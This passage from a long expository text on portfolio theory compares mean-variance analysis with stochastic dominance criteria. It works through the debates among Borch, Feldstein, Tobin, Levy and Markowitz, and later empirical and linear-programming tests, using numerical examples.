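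Levy and Sarnat's first stage therefore prevents some indefensible choices but does not correct the scores that lead to them. It also requires the investor to know each option's whole distribution, and an investor who knows this could apply further dominance tests instead of returning to means and variances.

### Feldstein's criticism of Tobin

The 1969 issue of the *Review of Economic Studies* that published Borch's note also contained Martin Feldstein's article on the limits of mean-variance analysis and James Tobin's comment on both. *When does 'All Eggs in One Risky Basket' Make Sense?* (Boyle and Conniffe, 2005) divides Feldstein's article into three criticisms: the objection about lognormal indifference curves, another about portfolios with several risky assets, and a third about Tobin's explanation of why people hold cash.

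In Tobin's model, risk aversion leads people to divide their money between cash and bonds. Feldstein considered an investor with logarithmic utility who puts a share q of wealth into bonds. Each dollar in bonds becomes x dollars, where x is lognormal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and cash earns nothing. The effect of a small increase in q on expected utility is the average of

(x − 1)/(1 + q(x − 1)).

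At q = 1 this average equals 1 minus the average of 1/x. If it is still positive there, the investor holds no cash at all. For a lognormal x, this happens when

μ > 1 + σ²/μ².

With an expected return of 5 percent, the investor puts everything into bonds unless the standard deviation is above about 23 percent. Feldstein thought that investors would often hold only bonds, which would make risk aversion a poor explanation of cash holdings.

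Boyle and Conniffe found that the result changes little with other plausible distributions of positive returns, but depends heavily on relative risk aversion, which is absolute risk aversion multiplied by wealth. This is 1 for logarithmic utility. For any other constant value R, the right-hand side of the condition becomes (1 + σ²/μ²) raised to the power R. At a standard deviation of 20 percent, an investor holds some cash only if R is above about 1.4. From historical share returns, Boyle and Conniffe conclude that the diversification seen in practice is consistent with an R of about 2.5, so most real investors seem to be more cautious than Feldstein's.

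The example is not evidence against using means and variances. According to Boyle and Conniffe, Mayshar (1978), in *A note on Feldstein's criticism of mean-variance analysis*, accepted the calculation but denied that it had any bearing on the shape of indifference curves or the validity of the method. A choice between one risky asset and a safe one satisfies the location-scale condition, so the method gives the right answer here. The possible portfolios form a straight line on Tobin's graph, from all cash at one end to all bonds at the other. If the investor's curves are flat enough, the best point is the all-bonds end.

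Jack Meyer went further and attributed the result to a hidden assumption that the investor cannot borrow. Boyle and Conniffe reject this because costless borrowing would only give the investor more wealth to put into bonds. They are right to reject it in Feldstein's case, but the reason is that a lognormal asset can lose almost all its value. A borrower might then end up with negative wealth, and an investor with logarithmic utility will not accept any chance of that. Meyer's explanation does fit assets with limited losses. If bonds return either 25 percent or −15 percent with equal chances, which gives the same mean of 5 percent and standard deviation of 20 percent, an investor with logarithmic utility would like to borrow a third of their wealth to buy more. If borrowing is impossible, this investor puts all their wealth in bonds.

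### Tobin's answer

Tobin's comment defended mean-variance analysis as useful. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, quote his complaint that the critics "owe us more than demonstrations that it rests on restrictive assumptions". He wanted from them a more general theory that could also predict how choices respond to changes in circumstances, as mean-variance analysis could. Johnstone and Lindley quote another of his remarks, that a business practitioner would not be amused to hear that "he should consult his utility and his subjective probabilities and then maximize".

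Tobin's demand was reasonable, and Rothschild and Stiglitz took it up. They called lottery A riskier than lottery B, when both have the same mean, if A has the same distribution as B plus random noise that averages zero whatever B pays. They proved that this holds exactly when every risk-averse person finds B at least as good as A, and they promised a second article applying the definition to economic problems.

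Tobin's comment is a weak answer to Borch, however. A practitioner can compare "45 or −5" with "25 or −5" without consulting a utility function, simply by noticing that 45 is more than 25, and would be even less satisfied with a method that does not distinguish the two. The point about probabilities is also weak, since calculating a mean and a variance requires them too.

Borch's objection may have affected Tobin personally. Johnstone and Lindley repeat a story from Knut Aase's biography of Borch that Tobin had plans and funding for a national institute to build mean-variance analysis into models of the whole economy, and seemed to drop the project after the two articles appeared. The story is second-hand and does not establish why the project ended. Johnstone and Lindley note that the objection had almost no effect on financial practice.

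### Which payoffs lead to dominated choices

How much this neglect matters depends on how often investors meet lotteries like Borch's. For an investor who scores lotteries by the mean minus c times the variance, there is a simple test. Suppose that a payoff x, which has probability p, rises by a small amount d. The mean μ rises by pd and the variance by 2p(x − μ)d, so the score changes by

pd × [1 − 2c(x − μ)].

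The increase in the payoff raises the score only if x is less than 1/(2c) above the mean. If no payoff in either lottery is further above that lottery's mean than this, the investor never prefers a dominated lottery, because we can turn the worse lottery into the better one by raising its payoffs gradually, and every lottery along the way stays within the limit. With c = 0.05 the limit is 10, while the prize in the first example is 99 above the mean. With c = 1/40 the limit is 20, while the payoff of 45 in Borch's better lottery is 25 above the mean.

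For small risks, a weight of c corresponds to an absolute risk aversion of 2c. The limit of 1/(2c) therefore equals wealth divided by relative risk aversion. If relative risk aversion is 2.5, as Boyle and Conniffe suggest, mistakes can arise only with payoffs that exceed the mean by more than 40 percent of wealth. For someone who has invested everything in a share portfolio with an annual standard deviation of 20 percent, such a payoff is two standard deviations above the mean over a year, and about seven over a month if monthly returns are independent. Even then, a mistake is possible only if a dominated alternative is also available.

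The formula can fail for investments with a small chance of a very large gain. Suppose an employee has wealth of 100 and relative risk aversion of 2.5, so that c is 1/80. The employer offers the employee free shares in a new company that have a 5 percent chance of being worth 250 and will otherwise be worthless. The shares have a mean of 12.5 and a variance of about 2,969, which gives a score of about −24.6. By this formula, the employee should be willing to pay up to 24.6 to avoid receiving them.

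## Gandhi and Saunders and the case for stochastic dominance

Levy and Sarnat wanted investors to discard dominated options and then return to means and variances. By 1981 some researchers were arguing that stochastic dominance was the better criterion altogether. That year Devinder Gandhi and Anthony Saunders published *The Superiority of Stochastic Dominance over Mean Variance Efficiency Criteria: Some Clarifications* in the *Journal of Business Finance and Accounting*. The title does not show what they clarified or what they thought of the quadratic and normal justifications. In *Stochastic Dominance*, an article about insurance companies, Gandhi, Saunders and Sugars (1981) make a similar claim, that dominance criteria are "superior or more efficient, in many cases" than those of traditional models.

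### An insurer's choice of portfolio

An insurance company chooses which risks to insure and how to invest its cash. Each combination of decisions produces what Gandhi and colleagues call a corporate portfolio, whose outcome is a probability distribution of the policyowners' surplus at some future date. The manager can first use established methods to remove every portfolio with an intolerably high probability of ruin. Many portfolios remain, and the article proposes using stochastic dominance to choose among them.

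The choice of criterion matters, for example, when an insurer can use the same capital either to take on catastrophe cover, which usually pays well but occasionally brings large claims, or to buy shares.

| Plan | Surplus | Mean | Variance | Certainty equivalent, logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe cover | 100 with probability 0.95, otherwise 20 | 96 | 304 | 92.3 |
| Shares | 77 or 113 with equal chances | 95 | 324 | 93.3 |

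Neither plan can ruin the company, so both pass the first test. The mean-variance rule then discards the shares, which have a lower mean and a higher variance. But an insurer with logarithmic utility prefers the shares, because the catastrophe cover has a one-in-twenty chance of using up most of the surplus. Second-order dominance does not rank the two plans, so the manager keeps both and can decide how much that risk matters.

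Keeping both plans open requires more information. The mean-variance rule needs only the mean and variance of each corporate portfolio, which the manager can calculate from estimates of the means, variances and covariances of its parts. A dominance test needs the whole distribution for each portfolio. Gandhi and colleagues concede that specifying so many distributions is "a formidable managerial problem in itself".

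### The pair credited to Hanoch and Levy

Variance gave too little weight to a rare loss in the insurer's case, but it can also give too much weight to a rare gain. Economists usually credit Hanoch and Levy's 1969 article with an example that compares two lotteries. Lottery X pays 1 with probability 0.8 and 100 with probability 0.2. Lottery Y pays 10 with probability 0.99 and 1,000 with probability 0.01.

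| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20.8 | 19.9 |
| Variance | 1,568 | 9,703 |
| Lowest payoff | 1 | 10 |
| Certainty equivalent, logarithmic utility | 2.5 | 10.5 |

The mean-variance rule ranks X above Y. But if the payoffs are a person's total wealth, someone with logarithmic utility values Y about four times as much as X. X leaves its holder with almost nothing four times out of five. Almost all of Y's variance comes from the chance of winning 1,000, which no one would want to avoid.

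It takes very little risk aversion to prefer Y. For someone with constant relative risk aversion R, let t be 10 raised to the power 1 − R. When R is below 1, comparing the two expected utilities shows that Y is better if

(t − 1)(t² − 19t + 80) > 0.

This holds for R between about 0.2 and 1, and investors with R of 1 or more also prefer Y. Only people nearly indifferent to risk prefer X. They include every quadratic investor whose utility rises all the way to 1,000, because the satiation point must then be at least 1,000, which makes relative risk aversion at a wealth of 20 at most about 0.02. The justification from quadratic utility is therefore valid for this pair, but it applies to people who hardly mind risk.

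Even so, Y does not dominate X. Its mean is lower, so a risk-neutral person prefers X. A person who has no use for wealth above 100 also prefers X, valuing it at 20.8 and Y at only 10.9, because the prize of 1,000 is no better to them than 100. Y does not dominate X at third or higher orders either, since people with a relative risk aversion of 0.1 satisfy the conditions on utility at every order and prefer X. Stochastic dominance keeps both lotteries in the efficient set, which avoids a bad recommendation but leaves the choice between them open.

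The two rules can disagree only when one ranks a pair and the other leaves it unranked. They never rank a pair in opposite directions, because a lottery that second-order dominates another has at least as high a mean and, if the means are equal, a lower variance. The mean-variance rule can therefore make two kinds of mistakes. It can discard options that some risk-averse people want, such as Y, and it can keep options that no risk-averse person would want when the better option also has a higher variance.

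### Comparing efficient sets

How much these mistakes matter depends on how often they arise with real investments, which several researchers tried to measure in the 1970s. Porter (1973), in *An Empirical Comparison of Stochastic Dominance and Mean-Variance Portfolio Choice Criteria*, described the conflict between the methods as an important issue in the financial literature and gave essentially the same two justifications for mean-variance analysis as Tobin. Levy and Hanoch (1970), Levy and Sarnat (1970), Porter and Gaumnitz (1972) and Aharony and Loeb (1977) also compared the methods.

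The basic method is to collect past returns on many portfolios, treat each past period as equally likely to recur, and apply both rules to every pair. With equally likely returns, the area test for second-order dominance only requires comparing running totals of each fund's returns, added from lowest to highest. One fund dominates another if its running total is never lower and is higher at least once.

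| Number of lowest returns added | Fund F (−4, 1, 3, 12) | Fund G (−5, 0, 5, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −5 |
| 2 | −3 | −5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 6 |

Fund F dominates fund G, so every risk-averse investor finds F at least as good. The mean-variance rule does not rank them, because F has a variance of 33.5 and G has a variance of 19.25. If F's best return had been 8 instead of 12, its variance would have been 18.5 and the rule would have ranked F above G. G therefore stays in the mean-variance efficient set partly because F's return was so high in its best year.

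The arithmetic was a serious burden at the time. A list of 900 portfolios contains about 400,000 pairs to compare. Porter, Wart and Ferguson published algorithms in 1973 to shorten the work. Sorting the portfolios by mean saves about half of it, since no portfolio dominates another with a higher mean.

A small efficient set is useful if the rule removed only portfolios that no client would want, but harmful if it removed portfolios like Y, so the number of portfolios in the set is not a good measure of a rule's quality. Neither rule's efficient set necessarily contains the other's, so a comparison has to identify which portfolios each rule removed and who would have wanted them.

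### The objection from 1975

*Efficient Algorithms for Conducting Stochastic Dominance Tests on Large Numbers of Portfolios* (1975), a comment on the algorithms paper of the same title, set aside the computational techniques and objected to the "logical inconsistency" of any attempt to compare the two criteria empirically.

Much of this is true. Whether the mean-variance rule agrees with expected utility on a given set of distributions is a mathematical question that return data cannot settle. If returns are jointly normal, the two rules have the same efficient set, and any difference in a sample is due to sampling error. If returns are neither normal nor in another suitable class, and investors do not have quadratic utility, then the mean-variance efficient set is no longer justified as a guide for all risk-averse people, even if it happens to contain about as many portfolios as the other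 set.

But the objection goes too far if it rules out every empirical comparison. Investors who use a method that is wrong in principle can still lose very little expected utility, and only data can show how much they lose. Researchers should measure that loss for the mean-variance efficient set, rather than how many portfolios the two sets have in common. Overlap is a poor measure because an investor could do almost equally well with either of two sets that share no portfolios, but much worse with a set that lacks only the best portfolio.

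### Fund performance

Researchers also applied dominance tests to investment funds, for which two-moment performance measures were standard. *Stochastic Dominance and the Performance of U.K. Unit Trusts* (1980) points out that William Sharpe's ratio of reward to variability uses only the mean and variance, and that the capital asset pricing measures of Jack Treynor and Michael Jensen derive from a mean-variance model. Studies using such measures had not agreed on whether American mutual funds outperformed the market, although most found that funds in general did worse.

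A fund's Sharpe ratio can fall when its returns improve. Suppose a fund beats the safe return by 1 percent in nine months out of ten and by 5 percent in the tenth. Its average excess return is 1.4 percent and its standard deviation is 1.2 percent, so the ratio is about 1.17. If the fund had beaten the safe return by 11 percent in the tenth month instead, the average would be 2 percent and the standard deviation 3 percent, and the ratio would fall to 0.67. A stochastic dominance test would rank the improved record first.

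The article also notes, drawing on a review by R. S. Carlson, that the answer to whether funds beat the market depends largely on the period studied and the index used to represent the market. A dominance test does not remove this difficulty, because both choices affect the whole distribution of returns, not just its mean and variance.

The period studied may also explain some apparent conflicts between the criteria. *Comparing mean variance tests with stochastic dominance tests when assessing international portfolio diversification benefits* found that a portfolio of only New Zealand assets dominated four internationally diversified ones, and contrasted this with earlier mean-variance findings. On the same returns, the mean-variance rule could not have ranked any of the four above the New Zealand portfolio. Any finding that favoured the international portfolios must have come from different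 returns or from something other than the rule, such as a Sharpe ratio. The Asian financial crisis, which the study lists among its keywords, could easily have made returns differ between periods.

### Counting only the downside

One response to the problem is to keep the mean but replace variance with semivariance, the average squared shortfall below some fixed level, with payoffs above that level counting as zero. According to *Semivariance and Stochastic Dominance* (1974), a rule that prefers a higher mean and a lower semivariance is more consistent with second-order dominance than the mean-variance rule. Every portfolio in the mean-semivariance efficient set is also in the second-order efficient set, with one minor exception for ties.

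If one lottery second-order dominates another, its mean is no lower and its semivariance is no higher, because minus the squared shortfall is a concave function that never falls as wealth rises. The mean-semivariance rule therefore removes any option that dominance removes, unless the two lotteries have the same mean and semivariance.

But the rule can also discard options that some risk-averse people want. If the fixed level is 20, lottery Y has a semivariance of 99 and X has one of about 289. X has the higher mean and Y the lower semivariance, so the rule does not rank them. If the level is 100, the semivariances are 8,019 for Y and 7,841 for X, and the rule discards Y, as the mean-variance rule did. The rule starts to discard Y at a level of about 90. A level of 20 suits an investor who mainly fears falling below 20, but the mathematics does not determine which level to use.

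### Large efficient sets

Defenders of mean-variance analysis can reply that a rule that ranks one option above another only when every risk-averse person would agree is often of little help. Among normal lotteries, second-order dominance rules out nothing that the mean-variance rule keeps. With other distributions, second-order dominance often fails to rank options on which almost everyone would agree. For example, a lottery that pays 1,000 except for a one-in-a-million chance of paying 9 does not dominate a sure 10, because somebody who needs 10 and has no use for more prefers the sure amount.

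This happens because a lottery cannot second-order dominate another whose lowest payoff is higher, even if the difference is slight, its own worst outcome is very unlikely, and the rest of its distribution is much better.

A dominance rule can rank more choices when fewer kinds of people have to agree. In *Standard Stochastic Dominance*, Post (2014) considers only people whose absolute risk aversion and absolute prudence, −u‴/u″, both fall as wealth rises. (Prudence governs how much people save as a precaution against future risks.) The first condition excludes quadratic utility and the person who has no use for more than 10. In historical data on American shares, Post found that shares in small companies whose prices had fallen were more attractive to this narrower group than mean-variance or earlier dominance criteria suggested. The returns on these shares have positive skewness, which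 appeals to people with falling risk aversion.

Even this narrower group disagrees about the sure 10. Anyone with constant relative risk aversion meets both of Post's requirements, but those whose relative risk aversion is above about 132 still take the sure amount. To remove that disagreement, the analyst has to cap risk aversion. A cap far below 132 would exclude hardly anyone, but when two options are more evenly matched, the ranking could depend on exactly where the analyst sets the cap.

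### Sampling error

The distributions in a dominance test are usually estimates, and estimates of rare losses are poor. Suppose that two funds earn 1 percent in an ordinary month and lose 20 percent in a crash. Fund F has a 1 percent chance of a crash each month and fund G a 2 percent chance, with all crashes independent. F first-order dominates G. Yet in a sample of 60 months, F has fewer crashes than G only about 51 percent of the time. The two funds have the same number of crashes and look identical about 31 percent of the time, and G appears to dominate F about 18 percent of the time. Even with 50 years of monthly returns, G appears to dominate F about 6 percent of the time.

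The mean-variance rule leads to the same mistake in the same samples, because the fund with more crashes in a 60-month sample almost always has both the lower mean and the higher variance.

Mean-variance analysis has an advantage only when the analyst has good reason to trust an assumption about the shape of the return distribution. If returns are normal, all 60 months help estimate the tails, because the standard deviation determines how likely extreme returns are. The estimated standard deviation then has a standard error of about 9 percent, while the distance from the mean to the worst month, on which a sample test for dominance depends heavily, varies by about 20 percent between samples. But if returns are not normal, a precise estimate of the standard deviation can give a badly misleading estimate of the chance of a large loss.

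A statistical test can at least distinguish a convincing difference from an accidental one. Tolley and Kosorok (1989), in *An Empirical Method of Comparing Risks Using Stochastic Dominance*, developed such a test of second-order dominance for actuaries. They considered expected utility hard to use directly because a person's utility function is difficult or impossible to determine in most situations, and because the data used for decisions about risk are noisy.

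Testing also makes the problem of large efficient sets worse. An analyst who demands strong evidence before discarding an option will rarely discard a good one by mistake, but will keep many bad ones. In the two-fund example, one extra crash in five years would not convince a careful analyst that either fund was better, so both would stay in the efficient set.

### Diversification

Testing assets in pairs leaves out the blends an investor could make from them. Suppose that asset H pays 100 if a coin lands heads and 36 if it lands tails, asset T pays the reverse, and a safe asset pays 66. None of the three dominates another, because H and T have the same distribution, and their mean of 68 is above the safe payoff while their lowest payoff is below it. But an even blend of H and T pays 68 either way. It first-order dominates the safe asset and second-order dominates H and T, so none of the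 three assets is worth holding on its own.

Markowitz's method covers all such blends from the start, but stochastic dominance long had no comparable procedure. In the late 1990s the operations researchers Ogryczak and Ruszczyński still wrote that it "does not provide a convenient computational recipe". They added that methods based on a mean and a measure of risk are easier to use but cannot represent all risk-averse preferences.

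Timo Kuosmanen and Thierry Post then developed ways to test a portfolio against every possible blend by linear programming, a standard technique for problems in which all the conditions are linear. Post's approach asks whether the portfolio is the best choice for at least one risk-averse person. Suppose that there are several equally likely scenarios and that short sales are impossible. Let the portfolio pay y_s in scenario s, and let asset i pay x_is. The test looks for positive weights w_s, never higher in a scenario where the portfolio pays more, such that for every asset i

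the sum over all scenarios of w_s(x_is − y_s) ≤ 0.

The weights are the marginal utilities of an imagined investor. If the inequality holds for every asset, this investor cannot gain by moving a little money from the portfolio into any one asset. Because utility is concave, larger moves cannot raise the investor's expected utility either.

With the safe asset as the portfolio, the conditions for H and T are

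34w_heads − 30w_tails ≤ 0

−30w_heads + 34w_tails ≤ 0.

Adding them gives 4(w_heads + w_tails) ≤ 0, which is impossible with positive weights. So no risk-averse person should put everything into the safe asset, a conclusion the pairwise tests did not produce.

Kuosmanen's approach searches directly for a better portfolio. It uses the fact that, when scenarios are equally likely, one portfolio is at least as good as another for all risk-averse people if it pays at least as much in every scenario as some averaged and reordered version of the other's payoffs. Averaging H's payoffs of 100 and 36 gives 68 in both scenarios, which is what the even blend pays. The drawback is that 500 months of returns require 250,000 averaging weights alone, compared with 500 weights in Post's test. But that test does not normally supply a dominating portfolio.

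Bowden proposed finding the efficient set with the kinked utility functions behind the area test, which are flat above some level. The best portfolio for each function can be found by linear programming. Bowden concluded that these portfolios include the best choice of every risk-averse investor and lie along a one-dimensional curve, as the mean-variance frontier does. A mix of two portfolios on the curve may not lie on it, so an adviser can't compute two efficient funds and let clients mix them.

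However, maximizing the kinked functions does not give every investor's best portfolio in all markets. Suppose three states are equally likely, securities that pay 1 in only one of these states cost 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and an investor has 1 to spend. With logarithmic utility, the investor spends a third on each security and receives 1.67, 1.11 or 0.67, depending on the state. An investor with a kink at 1.5 buys the cheapest payoffs first and receives 1.5, 1.5 or 0.5. Every kink at 1 or above leads to a portfolio that either pays the same in the two cheaper states or pays nothing in the most expensive one, so none of them gives the logarithmic investor's portfolio. With a kink below 1, many portfolios tie for best, so the function does not identify a particular one. In this market, the best choices of risk-averse investors fill a two-dimensional region, since any portfolio that pays most in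 the cheapest state and least in the most expensive one is best for some risk-averse investor.

### Dominance for people who are not always risk averse

More recent work has extended these methods to people who sometimes seek risk. In 2002 Moshe and Haim Levy defined prospect stochastic dominance, which ranks options for people who are risk averse over gains and risk seeking over losses, and Markowitz stochastic dominance, which ranks them for people with the opposite pattern. A risk-averse person prefers a certain loss of 5 to an even chance of losing 10 or nothing, but a person who is risk seeking over losses prefers the gamble. Arvanitis and Topaloglou (2017), in *Testing for Prospect and Markowitz stochastic dominance efficiency*, developed tests of both criteria that allow for full diversification. *Portfolio Optimization Based on Markowitz Stochastic Dominance Criteria* (2025) covers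 how to construct a portfolio instead of how to test one.

Researchers can also test whether a new class of assets is useful to a group of investors. The original assets "span" the larger set, which includes the new ones, if for every portfolio that includes new assets, some portfolio of the original assets is at least as good for everyone in the group. *Spanning analysis of stock market anomalies under Prospect Stochastic Dominance* (2020) applies this idea to trading strategies that seem to earn more than standard models predict. It describes stochastic dominance as a "model-free alternative" to mean-variance analysis because the statistical methods do not assume a particular distribution of returns.

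Other research defines orders of stochastic dominance between the first and second. As *Dynamic stochastic multi-attribute group decision-making based on fractional-order stochastic dominance criteria* (2026) explains, Huang and colleagues defined an order 1 + c, with c between 0 and 1, by limiting how strongly people may seek risk. Absolute risk aversion can be negative, but no lower than 1 − 1/c. At c = 1 this gives second-order dominance, and as c approaches 0 it approaches first-order dominance.

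For example, a sure 10 second-order dominates an even chance of 9 or 10.5, but a strong enough taste for risk makes the gamble attractive. The most risk-seeking people whom the limit allows have utility e^(kx), with k = 1/c − 1, and they find the sure amount at least as good if

e^(−k) + e^(k/2) ≤ 2.

This holds for k up to about 0.96, so the sure 10 dominates at every order from about 1.51 upwards. The 1.51 depends on the unit of money, because absolute risk aversion does. Mao and colleagues avoided this by limiting relative risk aversion instead.

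*Asymptotic fractional-order stochastic dominance with bounded relative risk aversion* (2026) uses their version to compare investments held for many periods. Suppose that the logarithm of wealth grows by an average of 6 percent a year with a standard deviation of 10 percent in one investment, and by 5 percent with a standard deviation of 20 percent in another, and that both are normal. After T years the riskier investment has the higher outcome only at percentiles more than

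√T × (6 − 5)/(20 − 10)

standard deviations above the middle of the distribution. That means the top 46 percent of outcomes after one year, the top 31 percent after 25 years and the top 16 percent after 100 years. The safer investment therefore becomes better over more of the distribution as the horizon lengthens, but it never first-order dominates the riskier one. However long the horizon, the riskier investment's very best outcomes remain higher, and somebody who cares enough about them will still choose it.

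## The defence that mean-variance analysis is a good approximation

The justifications from quadratic utility and normal returns are meant to show exact agreement with expected utility, but Markowitz thought that a practical method did not need it. Markowitz already saw "no inevitable connection" between expected utility and mean-variance analysis in 1959, in a remark that Johnstone and Lindley quote. Markowitz (2014), in *Mean–variance approximations to expected utility*, calls it a common mistake to say that the method assumes normal returns or quadratic utility. Either assumption is sufficient to justify the method, but neither is necessary. For practical use, Markowitz considered it necessary and sufficient that a careful choice from the mean-variance efficient set comes close to maximising expected utility for many different concave utility functions.

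This is a weaker requirement than exact agreement. A mean-variance function may be inaccurate for many lotteries, as long as the efficient set contains a portfolio nearly as good as the best one available. Whether it does depends on the returns investors face, so the claim is partly empirical. Markowitz and Kenneth Blay later named the opposing belief "the Great Confusion". Kritzman (2014), reviewing their book *Risk-Return Analysis*, thinks most students and practitioners of portfolio selection may share it.

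### Two quadratic approximations

Markowitz's argument starts from a Taylor approximation, which replaces a smooth curve near some point by a polynomial with the same slope and curvature there. Let R be the return on a portfolio, with mean E and variance V, and let U(R) be the utility of that return. Near a return of zero,

U(R) ≈ U(0) + U′(0)R + ½U″(0)R².

The average of R² is E² + V, so

expected utility ≈ U(0) + U′(0)E + ½U″(0)(E² + V).

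The second approximation uses the curve's slope and curvature at the mean return instead. The slope term then disappears, because R − E averages zero, and

expected utility ≈ U(E) + ½U″(E)V.

For logarithmic utility, U(R) = log(1 + R), the two formulas are E − ½(E² + V) and log(1 + E) − V/(2(1 + E)²). The table shows their values for three investments, each with a mean return of 10 percent and two equally likely outcomes.

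| Possible returns | Standard deviation | Exact expected utility | Approximation around zero | Approximation around the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% or −10% | 20% | 0.079 | 0.075 | 0.079 |
| 60% or −40% | 50% | −0.020 | −0.030 | −0.008 |
| 90% or −70% | 80% | −0.281 | −0.225 | −0.169 |

Markowitz found the second formula usually better, and in the first row it is almost exact. Both formulas are inaccurate in the last row, because a quadratic curve cannot fall as steeply as the logarithm does when the investor loses most of their wealth. At a return of −30 percent, log(1 + R) is −0.36 and the quadratic around zero gives −0.35. At −90 percent, the logarithm is −2.30 and the quadratic gives −1.31. Kritzman reports that Markowitz and Blay consider the approximation reliable for returns between −30 and +40 percent.

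Adding more terms to the polynomial does not always improve the approximation. Sears and Trennepohl warn that serious errors can occur when returns fall outside the range where the Taylor series converges. For logarithmic utility expanded around a zero return, the series does not converge for gains above 100 percent. At a gain of 200 percent, the true utility is 1.10, while the approximations with one, two, three and four terms are 2, 0, 2.67 and −1.33.

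Otto Loistl attacked the whole approach in 1976, but according to Markowitz his argument depended on entering a 30 percent gain as R = 30 instead of R = 0.3. The quadratic approximation to ln(1 + R) gives −420 at R = 30, where the actual value is 3.4, but 0.255 at R = 0.3, where the actual value is 0.262.

### How a local quadratic differs from quadratic utility

An investor with quadratic utility has a fixed satiation point, and puts less money at risk as wealth approaches it. The approximation's satiation point moves with wealth, because the quadratic is refitted at the investor's current wealth. For an investor with logarithmic utility, the quadratic around a zero return peaks at twice current wealth, whether that wealth is 50 or 5,000. This investor therefore puts more money at risk after becoming richer, as logarithmic utility implies. Arrow and Pratt's objection to quadratic utility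 still applies to the range of outcomes within a single choice, but not to the investor's behaviour at different levels of wealth.

The approximation around the mean uses a different quadratic for each lottery. Its score rises with the mean at the rate U′(E) + ½U‴(E)V. This rate is positive if the investor's absolute risk aversion falls with wealth, since U‴ is then positive. The score also falls with the variance, so such an investor always chooses from the efficient set.

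However, unless utility is quadratic, an approximate score calculated from the mean and variance is not the expected value of any utility function, and it can still lead to Borch's mistakes. Suppose a person with logarithmic utility is offered a free ticket with a 1 percent chance of winning ten times their wealth. The mean return is 10 percent and the variance is 0.99, so the approximation around the mean gives the ticket a score of about −0.31, which is lower than the score of 0 for having no ticket, even though the ticket is free. The ticket's true expected utility is 0.01 × log 11, or 0.024.

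### Samuelson's small-risk theorem

Paul Samuelson gave the approximation a firmer basis in *The Fundamental Approximation Theorem of Portfolio Analysis* (1970), which shows that the mean-variance portfolio becomes the best portfolio as risk shrinks to zero. The idea is easiest to see with one risky asset and a safe return of zero. Let the asset's return be

y = aσ² + σz,

with z as in Tobin's formula. An investor with wealth w puts an amount x into the asset. At the best x, the average of y × u′(w + xy) is zero. For small σ we can replace u′(w + xy) by u′(w) + xy × u″(w). Dividing the resulting condition by σ² and letting σ shrink to zero leaves

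a × u′(w) + x × u″(w) = 0.

So x equals a divided by absolute risk aversion. Since a is the mean return divided by the variance, this is the same formula that is exact for exponential utility and normal returns. Here it holds for any smooth concave utility function and any well-behaved distribution of z, but only in the limit.

In the theorem, the mean shrinks as fast as the variance, which is also what happens when the investment period gets shorter. If the mean shrank only as fast as the standard deviation, the investor would borrow to buy more and more of the asset, so the total risk would never become small.

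An example with logarithmic utility shows how quickly the approximation improves. Let z have the skewed distribution from earlier sections, equal to 2 with probability 0.2 and −0.5 otherwise. Under the limiting formula with a = 1, the investor puts exactly 100 percent of wealth into the asset.

| Standard deviation | Mean return | Best share of wealth | Part of the possible utility gain that a 100% share achieves |
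|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 152% | 90.4% |
| 10% | 1% | 119% | 97.7% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 108% | 99.4% |

The gain in the last column is relative to holding only the safe asset. The loss in utility is proportionally much smaller than the error in the amount invested, because expected utility is nearly flat around its maximum. When the standard deviation is 10 percent, the investor holds about a sixth less of the risky asset than would be best but loses only 2.3 percent of the gain.

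Later researchers extended the result. *Quadratic Approximations of the Portfolio Selection Problem* derives quadratic approximations even for returns with infinite means and variances. Judd and Guu (2000), in *Bifurcation Methods for Asset Market Equilibrium Analysis*, applied such expansions to whole markets and found them accurate at realistic variances as well as in the limit.

The theorem requires every outcome to shrink towards zero, which is a stronger condition than a small variance. Shortening the period from a year to a month makes ordinary price movements smaller, but it makes a sudden crash less likely without making it less severe.

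### Levy and Markowitz's tests

How small real risks need to be is an empirical question. Markowitz's 1959 book tried the approximations on a few historical return distributions, and Young and Trent did so in 1969 on a much larger sample. The best-known test is by Haim Levy and Markowitz (1979). They treated each investment's past returns as its true distribution, calculated its average utility, and compared this with an approximation that used only its mean and variance. A high correlation between the two across many investments meant that the approximation worked well. These were the correlations for logarithmic utility:

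| Investments | Return period | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 149 investment company portfolios | Year | 0.997 |
| 97 individual stocks | Year | 0.880 |
| The same stocks | Month | 0.995 |
| 19 random portfolios of five or six of these stocks | Year | 0.998 |

Single stocks gave the lowest figure because their annual returns vary most. Either a shorter period or a little diversification was enough to make the approximation good again, as one would expect from Samuelson's theorem.

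Levy and Markowitz also tried powers of 1 + R with exponents between 0.1 and 0.9, and exponential functions of the form −e^(−b(1+R)) with b between 0.1 and 10. For the investment companies, every correlation was at least 0.997 except those for the three most risk-averse exponential functions, with b = 3, 5 and 10, which were 0.949, 0.855 and 0.447 respectively.

They dismissed the last of these functions as pathologically risk averse. Someone with b = 10 would rather have a sure 10 percent return than an even chance of a blank cheque or no gain. Any sure return above 6.9 percent would be enough.

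This striking example does not fully explain away the low correlation, because the approximation fails here over losses, not blank cheques. At a return 40 percentage points below the mean, the exponential function with b = 10 is about 55 times as far below zero as it is at the mean, while the quadratic approximation is only 13 times as far. A person could dislike ordinary losses this strongly and still value a blank cheque highly, so the argument rules out the function but not the strong dislike of losses that makes the approximation fail. That dislike is unusual, however. With this function, relative risk aversion is 10 at current wealth, four times the value that Boyle and Conniffe inferred from how investors diversify.

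Aivazian, Callen and Krinsky, in *Mean-Variance Utility Functions and the Demand for Risky Assets*, credited Levy and Markowitz with rescuing mean-variance analysis from the "limbo" into which Borch and others had put it. Levy and Markowitz defended it on practical grounds, by showing that some mean-variance utility functions worked well for the lotteries offered by investment companies, although Borch had shown that none could work for every lottery.

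### From correlations to losses

Correlation is an indirect measure of how well the approximation works. If a few funds are much worse than the rest, an approximation that gives them much lower values can have a correlation close to 1 with expected utility and still misrank the best funds, which are the ones that matter. Levy and Markowitz also tested only a finite list of investments, whereas an investor who can blend assets has infinitely many portfolios to choose from.

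Kroll, Levy and Markowitz dealt with both problems in *Mean-Variance Versus Direct Utility Maximization* (1984). They considered every portfolio that investors could build from a set of securities under the standard constraints. For each utility function they searched the efficient set for the portfolio with the highest expected utility, and compared it with the best portfolio of all. They measured success by

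(utility of the efficient portfolio − utility of a naive portfolio) / (utility of the best portfolio − utility of a naive portfolio).

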